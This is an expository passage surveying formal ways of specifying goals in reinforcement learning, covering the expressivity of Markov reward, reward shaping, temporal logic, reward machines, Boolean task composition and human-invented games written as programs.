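A utility function scores a whole history, while a reward function scores each step. According to Sutton's reward hypothesis, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, that the system receives at each step.

If a reward can depend on everything that has happened so far, the four axioms are enough to make this true. Bowling and colleagues set the reward for a new step $t$ after a history $h$ to $u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$, the amount by which the step changes the history's utility. The rewards then add up to the utility of the whole history. But computing them can require a complete record of the past, and 20 moves with two options each already give over a million possible sequences of moves. Practical reinforcement learning mostly uses Markov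 rewards, which depend only on the latest step, so it matters which goals Markov rewards can express.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) identifies a very simple goal that Markov rewards can't express. Suppose a robot shuttles between two rooms on a fixed track. In each room it shows a red light (action 1) or a blue light (action 2), which doesn't affect where it goes next. Its owner wants the two rooms to have different colours and doesn't mind which room gets which. There are four deterministic policies, each named by its actions in rooms 1 and 2. Policy 12, for example, shows red in room 1 and blue in room 2, and its value is $V_{12}$. The owner accepts policies 12 and 21 and rejects 11 and 22.

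The value of any policy is a weighted sum of rewards, in which the weight on each state and action is the discounted number of times the policy is expected to visit that state and take that action. Because the track is fixed, every policy visits room 1 with the same total weight $d_1$ and room 2 with the same total weight $d_2$. If $R(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in room $s$, then

$$V_{12} + V_{21} = \big[d_1 R(1,1) + d_2 R(2,2)\big] + \big[d_1 R(1,2) + d_2 R(2,1)\big]$$

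$$V_{11} + V_{22} = \big[d_1 R(1,1) + d_2 R(2,1)\big] + \big[d_1 R(1,2) + d_2 R(2,2)\big]$$

The same four terms appear on both lines, so $V_{12} + V_{21} = V_{11} + V_{22}$ whatever the rewards are. If both acceptable policies scored higher than both unacceptable ones, the first sum would be larger than the second. Therefore, no Markov reward function can express what the owner wants.

The fixed track simplifies the algebra, but Abel and colleagues show that the goal remains inexpressible for any transition rules and any discount factor. It is a standard result that if a policy in a Markov decision process is not optimal, changing its action in some single state gives a policy that is at least as good. Here, any single change to an acceptable policy produces an unacceptable one, so an acceptable policy that was not optimal would be no better than some unacceptable policy. If both acceptable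 policies are optimal, both colours must be optimal in both rooms, so the unacceptable policies tie with them.

Goals that no reward function can express are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether any reward function separated each set from the remaining policies. In nearly every condition, some sets had no such reward function, and this became more common as the policies in a set became less alike. The check is efficient: it solves a set of linear inequalities and either returns a suitable reward function or establishes that none exists. It also works for several environments at once, but even if a goal can be expressed by some reward function in each environment separately, there may be no single reward function that expresses it in all of them.

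The owner could pick one combination and reward it. A reward of 1 for red in room 1 and for blue in room 2 makes policy 12 the best, and the owner would be happy with it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, accept that if expressing a task only means making one chosen policy optimal, Markov rewards can do so whenever that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. They prefer a stricter test, in which the reward must rank all policies correctly, because training on hard problems seldom finds the optimum. The robot's reward fails this test. It gives policy 21, which the owner likes just as much as 12, the lowest score of all four, so if a half-trained robot had found 21, further training would push it towards policies that the owner rejects.

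### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues identified exactly what a preference needs, beyond the four classical axioms, for a Markov reward to express it. They call the extra condition *temporal γ-indifference*. Let $A$ and $B$ be lotteries over histories, let $t$ be a single step, and let $t \cdot A$ mean that $t$ happens first and $A$ follows. The axiom requires a discount $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 for each step such that, for all $A$ and $B$,

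$$q\,(t \cdot A) + (1-q)\,B \;\sim\; q\,(t \cdot B) + (1-q)\,A, \qquad \text{where } q = \frac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}$$

The formula looks odd because it uses only lotteries and indifference, without assuming any utilities. Once utilities are available, dividing through by $q$ and rearranging gives something easier to read:

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big]$$

Adding the same step before two futures may weaken the preference between them, by a factor that depends only on that step, but can never reverse it. When $\gamma(t) = 1$, the axiom applies to a fair coin flip between two histories, one of which has an extra step at the start. The person must be indifferent to which history the step delays, even if one is much better than the other.

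Many people's eating habits break the axiom. Someone might prefer a pasta dinner ($A$) to a pizza dinner ($B$), but prefer the pizza after a pasta lunch ($t$). This person prefers $A$ to $B$ but $t \cdot B$ to $t \cdot A$. The left side of the equation is then negative while the bracket on the right is positive, so no discount between 0 and 1 can make the two sides equal. Wanting variety is not irrational, and the preference satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms if the person has a consistent utility for each whole day. The robot's owner has the same kind of preference, since the better colour in room 2 depends on the colour in room 1.

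The main theorem states that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if there are a Markov reward function $r$ and a discount $\gamma$ such that maximising expected utility reproduces the preference and

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

for every step $t$ and history $h$. Bowling and colleagues have since checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean. They also give an algorithm that builds the reward function and the discounts from a person's preferences.

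The theorem reduces the dispute over the reward hypothesis to a dispute over particular axioms. The fifth is the easiest to do without, because a designer can put the relevant history into the state, as with the mouse that earned its reward only if it had never stepped away from the cheese. If the state includes the last colour the robot showed, or what someone had for lunch, the conflict disappears. However, this makes the learning problem larger, and somebody has to know in advance which parts of the past matter.

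### Two reward functions for one goal

A reward function also affects how quickly a system learns. A mouse that is rewarded only when it happens upon the cheese may learn slowly, so a trainer might add a bonus of 0.3 for every step towards the cheese. But this bonus can teach the mouse to pace back and forth instead of reaching the cheese. On the row of five squares, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1 for the cheese, a mouse that walks straight to the cheese gets $0.3 + 0.9 \times 1.3 = 1.47$. A mouse that steps towards the cheese, steps back to the middle and repeats this for ever gets $0.3 / (1 - 0.81)$, or about 1.58.

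Ng, Harada and Russell found the safe form of such bonuses in 1999. The trainer gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, and adds the following to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose the square beside the cheese has a potential of 0.3 and all others have 0. Stepping onto that square now earns $0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.27$, and stepping back incurs a penalty of 0.3, which the discount reduces to 0.27. The two cancel, so pacing earns nothing, while the mouse that walks straight to the cheese still gets a return of 0.9, as it did without the bonus. Over any path, every intermediate potential cancels and only $-\Phi$ of the starting state remains. The returns of all policies from the same start therefore change by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same.

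Abel and Ho illustrate the same result with a marathon runner who aims each day to beat yesterday's time. Unless the runner also dislikes getting slower, the best plan is to alternate between slacking and improving. They compare proper shaping to rewriting a sentence from active to passive, which changes the form but keeps the meaning. Two systems with very different reward functions can therefore have the same goal, and comparing their rewards step by step would not reveal this.

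### Saying more, and what it costs

Designers who find Markov reward too narrow have many alternatives. The table applies several to a self-driving taxi and gives Abel and Ho's rating of what each can express.

| Goal language | What the taxi's designer could say | Expressivity, as Abel and Ho rate it |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | Lose 1 point per minute and 10,000 per crash | Baseline |
| Distributional | Learn the whole spread of future totals, but still rank by the average | Same as Markov reward |
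| Average reward | Earn as much per hour as possible in the long run | Greater |
| Constrained | Be quick, but use at most 10 units of energy per trip on average | Greater |
| Lexicographic | Minimise crash risk, and consider speed only to break ties | Greater |
| Risk-sensitive | Prefer a reliable half hour to a gamble with a slightly better average | Greater |
| Satisficing | Treat any trip under 40 minutes as good enough | Greater |

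Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating objectives, pair by pair, and proved that moving from discounted to average reward also loses some expressive power. Average reward ignores anything that happens only early on. Unlike discounted reward, it cannot rank a taxi that learned its job without a crash above one that crashed in its first week and has driven identically since. Abel and Ho add that average reward is harder to compute.

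Markov reward's great advantage is that it permits *dynamic programming*, in which a computer works out the value of each state from the values of the states that follow it. The best action then depends only on the current state, and one policy is optimal from every starting point. The richer languages give up some of this, and constraints give up a good deal. Suppose the taxi has three routes:

- the normal route takes 30 minutes and 10 units of energy;
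- the motorway takes 20 minutes and 12 units;
- the back roads take 40 minutes and 4 units.

With an average budget of 10 units, the designer prefers the normal route to the motorway, which exceeds the budget. If each route is mixed half-and-half with the back roads, the normal mixture averages 35 minutes and 7 units, and the motorway mixture averages 30 minutes and 8 units. Both are within budget, so the designer now prefers the faster motorway mixture. This reversal violates independence, as Bowling and colleagues show with a similar example. The best policy is to choose at random before each trip, taking the motorway three times in four and the back roads otherwise, for an average of 25 minutes and exactly 10 units. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, note that, besides needing to randomise, a policy under constraints may be optimal only for some starting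 points.

Putting safety strictly first has better mathematical properties. The mathematician Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that someone who satisfies every classical axiom except continuity still maximises expected utility, but the utility is a list of numbers compared in order, like the letters of words in a dictionary. Shakerinava and colleagues derive a two-number version by assuming that one outcome is so bad that no gain in speed can compensate for even the smallest extra chance of it. The first number tracks the probability of safety, and the second tracks the utility of the trip if it is safe. They prove that, with suitable discounting, a single deterministic policy is still optimal from every starting point. They concede, however, that goals which permit no trade-off may be uncommon, and good algorithms for them are harder to find. The taxi example suggests why such goals may be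 uncommon, since a taxi with this goal would stay parked if driving carried any more risk of a crash than parking.

Risk aversion often violates the fifth axiom. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a sure reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. A designer can capture this preference with a utility that rises more slowly as the total reward grows, which satisfies the four classical axioms. But whether to gamble then depends on how much reward the system has already collected, which a Markov reward cannot take into account. As in the pasta example, a designer can fix this by adding the running total to the state.

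Skalse and Abate also show that if a single Markov reward reproduces a ranking based on several rewards, then some fixed weighting of those rewards reproduces it too. A single reward can therefore express "three points for safety plus one for speed" but not, except in degenerate cases, "be as good as possible on whichever is worse". A designer can express many more goals by keeping the rewards separate. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that several rewards can pick out any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate ones. For the robot with the lights, two rewards are enough. One counts red, the other counts blue, and the owner requires that neither total be zero.

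The number of rewards can grow quickly, though. Subramani and colleagues show that the full expressive power of this approach requires one reward for every combination of state, action and next state. The mouse on its row has ten states (five squares and two places for the cheese) and two moves, so it would need $10 \times 2 \times 10 = 200$ reward functions. A ranking of all policies can express anything in this framework, but the designer would have to rank 1,024 policies for the mouse, even if it never randomises. Subramani and colleagues conclude that none of the formalisms they studied, including temporal logic, which specifies what must happen and when, is both the most expressive and easy to optimise.

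Some goals concern what an agent could do, rather than its history. Skalse and Abate discuss instructions such as "always be *able* to return to the start". Two robots could take the same path through the same rooms, but if the door behind one is open and the door behind the other is locked, only the first has obeyed. A reward based only on what the robots did will usually miss this difference.

### All-or-nothing goals

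Everyday goals rarely come with numbers, and neither do the goals of classical planning, which are conditions that a plan either meets or fails. *Preferential Semantics for Goals* (Wellman and Doyle, 1991) examines what such a condition implies about preferences. It can't mean that every outcome that meets the goal is better than every outcome that doesn't. A hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas would be better off staying hungry and winning the lottery than getting rotten bananas, or getting good ones after an exhausting search. A planner that considers only the goal also can't choose between two plans that both achieve it, or decide what to do when no plan does.

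Their solution is to read a goal as a preference with all else equal. Describe each outcome by whether it meets the condition $g$ and by everything else about it, $w$. Then $g$ is a goal if

$$(g, w) \succsim (\text{not } g, w) \quad \text{for every } w \text{ that can occur with both}$$

A monkey whose goal is to have bananas prefers bananas to no bananas when the effort, the quality and the lottery result are the same. Defining goals through such preferences puts symbolic goals and utilities into one framework, in which a goal is a simple, partial summary of the preferences.

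What counts as "all else" depends on the features used to describe the world. Wellman and Doyle give the example of a person who likes wearing a raincoat in the rain but dislikes wearing one indoors. If "I am wearing a raincoat" and "I am out in the rain" are separate features, wearing a raincoat is not a goal, because the preference reverses with the weather. But a stranger feature, such as "I am wearing a raincoat and not out in the rain", cannot stay fixed when the person takes the coat off indoors. The only comparisons left are outdoors in the rain, so wearing a raincoat becomes a goal. A more natural fix is to state the deeper goal of staying dry. A formal goal therefore depends on a choice of features that its formula doesn't show, and a designer who picks the wrong ones can write down a goal that nobody has.

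Goals of this kind also leave many decisions open. They rank one plan above another only if the first achieves everything the second does and is otherwise the same, so they don't determine whether the monkey should choose bananas or safety. Wellman and Doyle prove that when achieving two things together is a goal, neither has to be a goal by itself, since each may have unwelcome side effects. Splitting a goal into parts, as planning programs routinely do, can therefore fail.

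### Goals as models of the world

All of these languages treat a goal as a way of ranking outcomes. In *On Goal-Models*, an essay from February 2026, Richard Ngo argues for replacing the ranking with a *goal-model*, which is the same kind of thing as a world model except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. He sees utility functions as global but shallow, because they score every possible world but usually on a few simple features, such as how much people consume, and goal-models as local but deep. For example, an architect planning a great cathedral has a detailed idea of how its parts should fit together, but may not know how to score a mediocre one, or whether a 30% chance of one design is worth a 50% chance of another.

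In the utility theorem's terms, the architect's preferences are incomplete. Ngo thinks the question about percentages is the wrong one, because the architect can keep moving towards the ideal without answering it. A guided rocket, like the target-seeking torpedo, corrects its course without calculating how bad each possible miss would be. This approach suits agents that are already close to their goals. A school student who wants to run a large company has nothing to steer by yet and must choose among plans, which requires comparing the plans' chances of success. Ngo suggests that people make even these choices by steering towards an idea of who they are, but he doesn't explain how that would let them compare those chances.

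A reader's comment on the essay describes a working example, the *decision transformer*. Engineers train a network to predict what happens in recorded games, tell it that the player eventually wins, and let it predict the player's next move. The network plays reasonably well without a utility function. But treating a goal as a kind of prediction can go wrong, because the move a winner would probably make is not always the move most likely to win, and the network does not model cause and effect. A similar network trained on people's lives, and told that someone ends up rich, might predict that they buy a yacht, even though the purchase would be a result of their wealth and not its cause.

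Levine gives a mathematical version of the idea, from a theory in neuroscience called active inference, and sets it beside expected utility. Both views start with an agent that has a world model and cannot see the state of the world, $z_t$, directly. It receives observations $x_t$. A utility maximiser picks the policy with the highest expected utility. An active predictor has a *goal distribution* $g$ instead, which gives high probability to observations it would like to receive, and it picks the policy $\pi$ with the lowest *expected free energy*:

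$$\mathcal{F}(\pi) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[-\log g(x_t)\right] \;-\; \sum_t I_\pi(z_t; x_t)$$

The quantity $-\log g(x)$ is the surprise of seeing $x$ for an agent that expects observations to follow the goal distribution $g$. If an animal's goal distribution is concentrated on a body temperature of 37°C, being cold is surprising, and the animal acts to remove that surprise. The mutual information $I_\pi(z_t; x_t)$ measures how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden state from each observation.

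Minimising expected surprise is the same as maximising expected utility with $u = \sum_t \log g(x_t)$, so the surprise term adds no expressive power. Levine notes that any bounded utility on single observations can take this form. Without the information term, the formula is a reward that depends only on the current observation, and it has the same problem with the robot's two lights.

A utility maximiser values information only for what it can do with it, and working that out may take a great deal of planning. The information term makes an active predictor value information directly, which requires less planning but can distract it with irrelevant facts. Suppose a coin lies under a cup and has nothing to do with the cheese. If the mouse's goal distribution gives equal probability to seeing heads, seeing tails and not looking, then looking lowers its free energy by $\log 2$, about 0.69, and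 the mouse would give up a little cheese to look.

How strongly the agent favours cheese over curiosity depends on the scale of its utilities, which its preferences don't determine. Doubling every utility leaves a utility maximiser's choices unchanged, as the theorem guarantees, but in the free-energy formula it squares the ratios between the probabilities in $g$ and halves the weight of curiosity relative to the goal. Someone therefore has to choose the scale without guidance from the formula. The formula also defines the goal over what the agent observes, so a convincing picture of cheese would satisfy the goal as well as real cheese unless other observations revealed the difference.

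Ngo would probably not accept the formula as a definition of a goal-model. He complains that describing a world model by the observations it predicts is like describing a parliament by the laws it passes, which leaves out how the members reach agreement. He pictures many partial models that sometimes conflict, with most conflicts resolved locally. Another reader suggests that such goals could be easier to repair than a utility function when an agent discovers that something it cared about doesn't exist, because the model records how the parts of the goal relate to one another. But Ngo calls the idea inchoate and admits that he doesn't know what a world model is. His essay gives no rule for resolving the conflicts, so an architect who can afford only the tower or the nave could not yet use it to choose between them.

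## Goals as logical formulas, automata and programs

Unlike Ngo's goal-models, logic and programming languages have exact rules for building large expressions from small ones, so they are strong candidates for the single goal language that the expressibility claim requires.

### From final states to histories

Classical planners mostly read their goals in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Malik Ghallab and colleagues wrote for a planning competition in 1998. A PDDL user lists the predicates that describe the world and defines each action by the conditions it needs and the changes it makes. The user then gives a starting situation and a goal, for example:

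`(and (lever-down) (at mouse cheese-square))`

The planner looks for a sequence of actions that ends in a state where this expression is true. This works if the mouse has to press a lever that stays down. If the lever springs back up, the final state no longer shows whether the mouse touched it. The final state may also not show whether the mouse swam through water, because it may be dry by the time it reaches the cheese. Later versions of PDDL added conditions on the states along the way. Abel and Ho rate goals that specify only the final state as no more expressive than Markov reward, and temporal logic as more expressive.

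*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) describes whole histories. It takes the usual "and" ($\wedge$), "or" ($\vee$) and "not" ($\neg$) and adds operators for time:

- $\Diamond p$ (*eventually*): $p$ is true now or at some later step.
- $\Box p$ (*always*): $p$ is true now and at every later step.
- $p \;\mathcal{U}\; q$ (*until*): $q$ is true now or at some later step, and $p$ is true at every step before that.

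There is also a "next" operator for the following step. Suppose the mouse should touch a lever, then reach the cheese, and never enter water. In LTL this is

$$\Diamond(\text{lever} \wedge \Diamond\,\text{cheese}) \;\wedge\; \Box\,\neg\text{water}$$

The nested brackets require the mouse to reach the cheese after touching the lever. Without them, $\Diamond\,\text{lever} \wedge \Diamond\,\text{cheese}$ would also be satisfied if the mouse reached the cheese first and the lever afterwards. The nested formula still allows the mouse to visit the cheese early, as long as it comes back after touching the lever. Adding $\neg\text{cheese} \;\mathcal{U}\; \text{lever}$ rules out the early visit.

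A history either satisfies a formula or does not, so Subramani and colleagues rank policies by their probability of satisfying the formula.

### A machine that pays rewards

Reinforcement learning algorithms need rewards, and a formula doesn't provide any until something checks it. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, describe a small automaton that can do this. A simple reward machine has a finite set of states $U$, a starting state $u_0$, a set of terminal states $F$ and two functions:

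$$\delta_u : U \times 2^{\mathcal{P}} \to U \cup F \qquad\qquad \delta_r : U \times 2^{\mathcal{P}} \to \mathbb{R}$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the list of events (lever, cheese and water), and $2^{\mathcal{P}}$ is the set of all their combinations. At each step the machine receives the events that have just occurred. The function $\delta_u$ determines its next state, and $\delta_r$ determines the reward.

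One difficulty is the word "never". When the mouse reaches the cheese, nobody can know whether it will fall into the water an hour later. The simplest solution is to end the trial at the cheese, so that "never" means "not during this trial". *Skill Machines* (2022) notes that formulas about finite histories like this one convert into reward machines that pay 1 on completion and 0 otherwise. The mouse's machine looks like this:

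| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ (lever not yet touched) | Lever | $u_1$ | 0 |
| $u_0$ | Water | End of trial | 0 |
| $u_0$ | Anything else, including cheese | $u_0$ | 0 |
| $u_1$ (lever touched) | Cheese | End of trial | 1 |
| $u_1$ | Water | End of trial | 0 |
| $u_1$ | Anything else | $u_1$ | 0 |

The mouse starts in the middle of a row of five squares, with water at the far left, the lever next to the water and the cheese at the far right. Stepping onto the cheese square earns a reward of 0 when the machine is in $u_0$ and 1 when it is in $u_1$, although the mouse makes the same move between the same two squares. The reward is therefore not Markov if the state is only the mouse's square.

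This also affects what the mouse can learn. A deterministic policy that depends only on the square must always move in the same direction from the middle. If it goes right, the mouse reaches the cheese without touching the lever. If it goes left, the mouse touches the lever, returns to the middle and repeats this forever. Once the policy also receives the machine's state, it can go left in $u_0$ and right in $u_1$, and the mouse finishes in four moves. Designers who repair a Markov reward by adding history to the state have to work out which parts of the past matter. Here the formula determines what to remember, which takes only one extra bit.

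Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that someone has to program the reward function, so there is little reason to hide its structure from the learner. Suppose the mouse happens to reach the cheese before touching the lever. An ordinary learner concludes that the cheese is worthless at this stage. In one of their methods, the learner also checks what reward the reward machine would have given for the same step in state $u_1$. That reward is 1, so the mouse learns the way to the cheese before it needs to go there. With Q-learning, this method still converges to an optimal policy.

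### What formulas and machines leave out

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes LTL as declarative, because a formula specifies what should happen, and reward machines as procedural, because they specify how to reward the agent. A formula can be much shorter than the equivalent reward machine. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) mention Gareth Wild, who set himself the goal of parking in every space of a supermarket car park. For 100 spaces, the formula is a hundred "eventually" clauses joined by "and". A reward machine must track which spaces he has used, so it needs a state for every subset, or $2^{100}$ states.

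Subramani and colleagues prove that linear temporal logic and reward machines can each express goals that the other cannot. The formula $\Box\Diamond\,\text{nest}$ requires the mouse to keep returning to its nest for ever. No finite stretch of behaviour settles whether it does, and reward machines cannot express conditions on infinite sequences. Reward machines also have a fixed number of states, so they cannot count without limit, which they would need to do to check that the mouse ate exactly as often as it pressed the lever. The formula "eventually cheese" is true however long the mouse takes to reach the cheese, whereas a reward machine with discounting gives a higher return to a faster mouse.

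Discounting can also change the goal when a formula is translated into a reward machine. In a larger grid, a short route to the cheese might run beside the water, with a 10% chance that the mouse slips in, while a safe route takes two moves longer. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two extra moves multiply the safe route's return by $0.9^2 = 0.81$, while the risk multiplies the short route's expected return by 0.9. The risky route therefore has the higher expected return, although the safe one is more likely to make the formula true. *Skill Machines* avoids this problem by assuming that actions have no random effects.

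### Combining goals

In Abel and Ho's example of the rat and the three cheeses, goal $A$ is the big cheese and the small blue one, and goal $B$ is the big cheese and the small pink one. Write $\pi^*_A$ for the best policy for goal $A$ and $\oplus$ for combination. The example shows that

$$\pi^*_A \oplus \pi^*_B \;\neq\; \pi^*_{A \oplus B}$$

Suppose the rat is at $(0,0)$, the blue cheese at $(-2,2)$, the pink at $(2,2)$ and the big one at $(0,4)$, and the trial ends when the rat reaches the big cheese. The best policy for $A$ starts diagonally left and the best policy for $B$ starts diagonally right, so their average goes straight up between the small cheeses. The rat does much better if it follows $A$'s policy as far as the blue cheese and then switches to $B$'s, which takes it to the pink cheese and then the big one. No route that collects all three is shorter. The rat needs to know when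 to switch, and a reward machine's state records that.

Training a separate behaviour for each transition of a reward machine does not always produce the best overall behaviour. Toro Icarte and colleagues tried this on a task that required fetching coffee and delivering it to an office. The coffee-fetching behaviour learned to go to the nearest coffee station, even if another one lay closer to the office. The whole trip could therefore be longer than necessary, even though each behaviour was optimal for its own subgoal.

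Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning*, found conditions under which an agent can combine what it has learned without losing optimality. The tasks must share the same states, actions and transition rules, and actions must have no random effects. The tasks may differ only in the rewards for the states where an episode can end, and each reward must take one of two values, one for wanted end states and one for unwanted ones.

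The agent learns an extended value function $\bar{Q}(s, g, a)$, which works like the $Q(s, a)$ of Q-learning but has a separate value for each end point $g$ that the agent might head for. It can then combine tasks by arithmetic:

$$\bar{Q}_{A \vee B} = \max(\bar{Q}_A, \bar{Q}_B) \qquad \bar{Q}_{A \wedge B} = \min(\bar{Q}_A, \bar{Q}_B) \qquad \bar{Q}_{\neg A} = \bar{Q}_{\text{all}} + \bar{Q}_{\text{none}} - \bar{Q}_A$$

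Here $\bar{Q}_{\text{all}}$ belongs to the task in which every end point is wanted, and $\bar{Q}_{\text{none}}$ to the task in which none is.

The extra argument $g$ is essential. Suppose a building has four rooms, and one task is to reach either top room while another is to reach either left room. An agent in the bottom right room has learned to go up for the first task and left for the second, because those rooms are nearest. Ordinary value functions would contain no information about the top left room, the only one that satisfies both tasks, but the extended ones do. Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained an agent on only these two tasks, which gave it enough information for all 16 tasks that the algebra can build from them, including "top or left but not both".

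Their four-room rewards also show that averaging two tasks' rewards can lead an agent to the wrong room. The agent gets 2 for ending in a goal room and loses 0.1 per step. If ending in any other room also gives −0.1, the average is 2 for the top left room, which is a goal in both tasks, and 0.95 for a room that is a goal in only one. The difference is 1.05, so the agent will end in the wrong room whenever the right one is at least 11 steps further away.

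Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, show that each task in the algebra is just a set of wanted end points, so four rooms allow 16 tasks. An agent needs to learn only two value functions, $\bar{Q}_{\text{all}}$ and $\bar{Q}_{\text{none}}$. For any other task, it copies the values for wanted end points from $\bar{Q}_{\text{all}}$ and the rest from $\bar{Q}_{\text{none}}$. In a building with 16 goals, the original method learns six value functions, and the extra training did not improve final performance. The result suggests that most of the agent's competence comes from learning to reach every end point separately, and that the logic only selects among them.

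This independence fails when actions have random effects. For example, a mouse can pull one of three ropes. The first always delivers either cheese or water, with equal probability. The second delivers cheese 60% of the time and otherwise nothing, and the third does the same with water. If the goal is "cheese or water", the mouse should pull the first rope. But that rope scores 0.5 for each, so the maximum rule selects one of the other two, each of which scores 0.6 for one of them. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that in the worst case every non-empty set of goals needs a different action, which for 16 goals means 65,535 cases. Nangue Tasse and colleagues had reported that violating their assumptions did little harm. In the newer experiments, this held when the agent rarely slipped, but both methods fell further below the optimum as slips became more frequent.

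Even without randomness, "and" in this algebra requires a single end point that satisfies both tasks. No square contains both the lever and the cheese, so "lever and cheese" is the empty set. Abel and Ho's request for three cheeses in different places is also empty. *Skill Machines* handles such goals by using the algebra within each stage and an automaton to move from one stage to the next. Other researchers have trained agents to follow formulas absent from their training.

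### Games as programs

Designers chose all the goals discussed so far to suit a formalism, but Davidson and colleagues started with goals that people invented. They put online participants in a simulated child's bedroom with balls, blocks and other objects, and asked each to make up a single-player game with a scoring system. Participants described their games in ordinary English and could play and revise them. The final collection has 98 games.

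The researchers translated each game by hand into a program. They first tried PDDL, but people kept specifying things that had no clear equivalent in it, so they extended it into a language of their own. Every program has *preferences*, which describe what the player should do, and *scoring* rules, which turn the number of successes into points. It may also describe how to set up the room and when the game ends. Throwing a ball into a bin looks roughly like this:

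```
(then (once (agent_holds ?ball))
      (hold (and (not (agent_holds ?ball)) (in_motion ?ball)))
      (once (and (not (in_motion ?ball)) (in ?bin ?ball))))
```

`once` refers to a single moment and `hold` to a stretch of time. An interpreter converts the program into a kind of reward machine, runs it over a recording of someone's play and returns a score.

Writing the games as programs made it possible to count their parts. These had 126 different structures, ignoring which objects were involved. The five most common structures made up almost half of all occurrences, and half of the structures appeared only once. People thus reused a few structures heavily and added rare ones of their own. They also relied on physical common sense, since some threw blocks but nobody tried to stack balls.

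To check the translations, the researchers ran the programs on recordings of the participants. Of the 98 people, 86 satisfied at least one part of their own game's program, and 56 satisfied all of it. This is moderately good evidence that the programs captured what people meant. Some people may have failed to satisfy an accurate program because they missed their throws, and a program can match someone's play while leaving out part of what they meant.

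The next step was a model that invents games. It scores a program $g$ by

$$f(g) = \theta \cdot \phi(g)$$

where $\phi(g)$ is a list of 89 features, such as the program's size, whether it uses every object it mentions, and whether anyone in the recordings ever did what it asks. To learn the weights $\theta$, the researchers made 1,024 damaged copies of each human game by replacing a random part with random code, and trained the model to score the originals higher. An evolutionary search then filled an archive of 2,000 slots, each for a different type of game. It repeatedly altered a game from the archive and kept the result if its slot was empty or held a worse game. The search began with random programs and not with human games.

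A hundred new participants rated games on scales from 1 to 5. Games were "matched" if they came from a slot that also contained a human game, and "unmatched" otherwise.

| Average rating | Human games | Matched | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 3.94 | 3.92 | 3.33 |
| Fun to play | 2.52 | 2.43 | 2.07 |
| Creative | 2.32 | 2.21 | 2.14 |
| Human-like | 2.81 | 2.67 | 2.12 |

Raters showed no significant preference between human and matched games on any of seven questions. In most pairs, the two games were satisfied by quite different stretches of recorded play, so the matched games were not just copies. Unmatched games were rated clearly worse on understanding, fun and human-likeness. Their parts often made sense individually but not together, as when a game combined throwing golf balls with unrelated block placement. Human games filled only 47 of the 2,000 slots, so the model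 matched people in a small region of the space and produced weaker games in the rest. Raters also found games with higher model scores easier to understand but less creative.

Raters read English descriptions that the language model GPT-4 had generated from the programs, even for the human games, rather than the inventors' own words. The descriptions of the human games therefore left out anything lost when those games were translated into programs by hand. Raters also agreed poorly with one another.

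The translation is stronger evidence for the expressibility claim than the ratings are. Davidson and colleagues formalised 98 of the 106 distinct games that met their rules, leaving out six as unclear and two as too complex. This is impressive, but the rules required a score, which excluded vague goals. They acknowledge that not all goals are equivalent to games and that their model depends on this one room and on physical common sense. They didn't train any agent on the programs, so they didn't test the generality and rationality claims.

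### Where the vocabulary comes from

Every language in this section starts from basic terms such as "lever", "in" or "holds", and needs a way to determine when they are true. In a reward machine, the *labelling function*, $L(s, a, s')$, takes a step from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ and returns the events that occurred. In a grid, a programmer can write this function in one line because each event corresponds to a square. For a robot with a camera, recognising that it has touched a lever may be harder than any problem the formula adds. Even in their simulated bedroom, Davidson and colleagues left a few rarely used predicates out of the interpreter because they were too complex to implement.

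Rare recognition errors can also ruin a long task. If a detector falsely reports water on 1% of steps, the chance of at least one false report over 100 steps is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. A single false report ends the mouse's trial. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) addresses this kind of unreliability.

*Goals and the Structure of Experience* offers a partial answer. An agent could let its goal determine how it describes the world, instead of describing the world first and then stating a goal in those terms. The idea comes from the seventh-century Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, who argued that people group things under a concept because those things serve the same purpose, so a thirsty person counts many different objects as cups.

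Suppose six routes lead from your home to the park. If you only want to get there, all six are equivalent, and one category is enough. If you also want coffee on the way, you need two categories, for the routes that pass the café and those that don't. The paper calls such categories *telic states*. Formally, a goal $g$ is a preference ordering over probability distributions of experiences, where an experience is a sequence of observations and actions. The telic states are the groups of distributions that the goal ranks as equal:

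$$\mathcal{S}_g = \Delta(\mathcal{H}) / \sim_g$$

$\Delta(\mathcal{H})$ is the set of all distributions over experiences, and $\sim_g$ means "equally good for goal $g$". An agent learns by changing its policy $\pi$ to reduce its distance from a desired telic state $S$:

$$R = \min_{P \in S} D_{KL}(P \,\|\, P_\pi)$$

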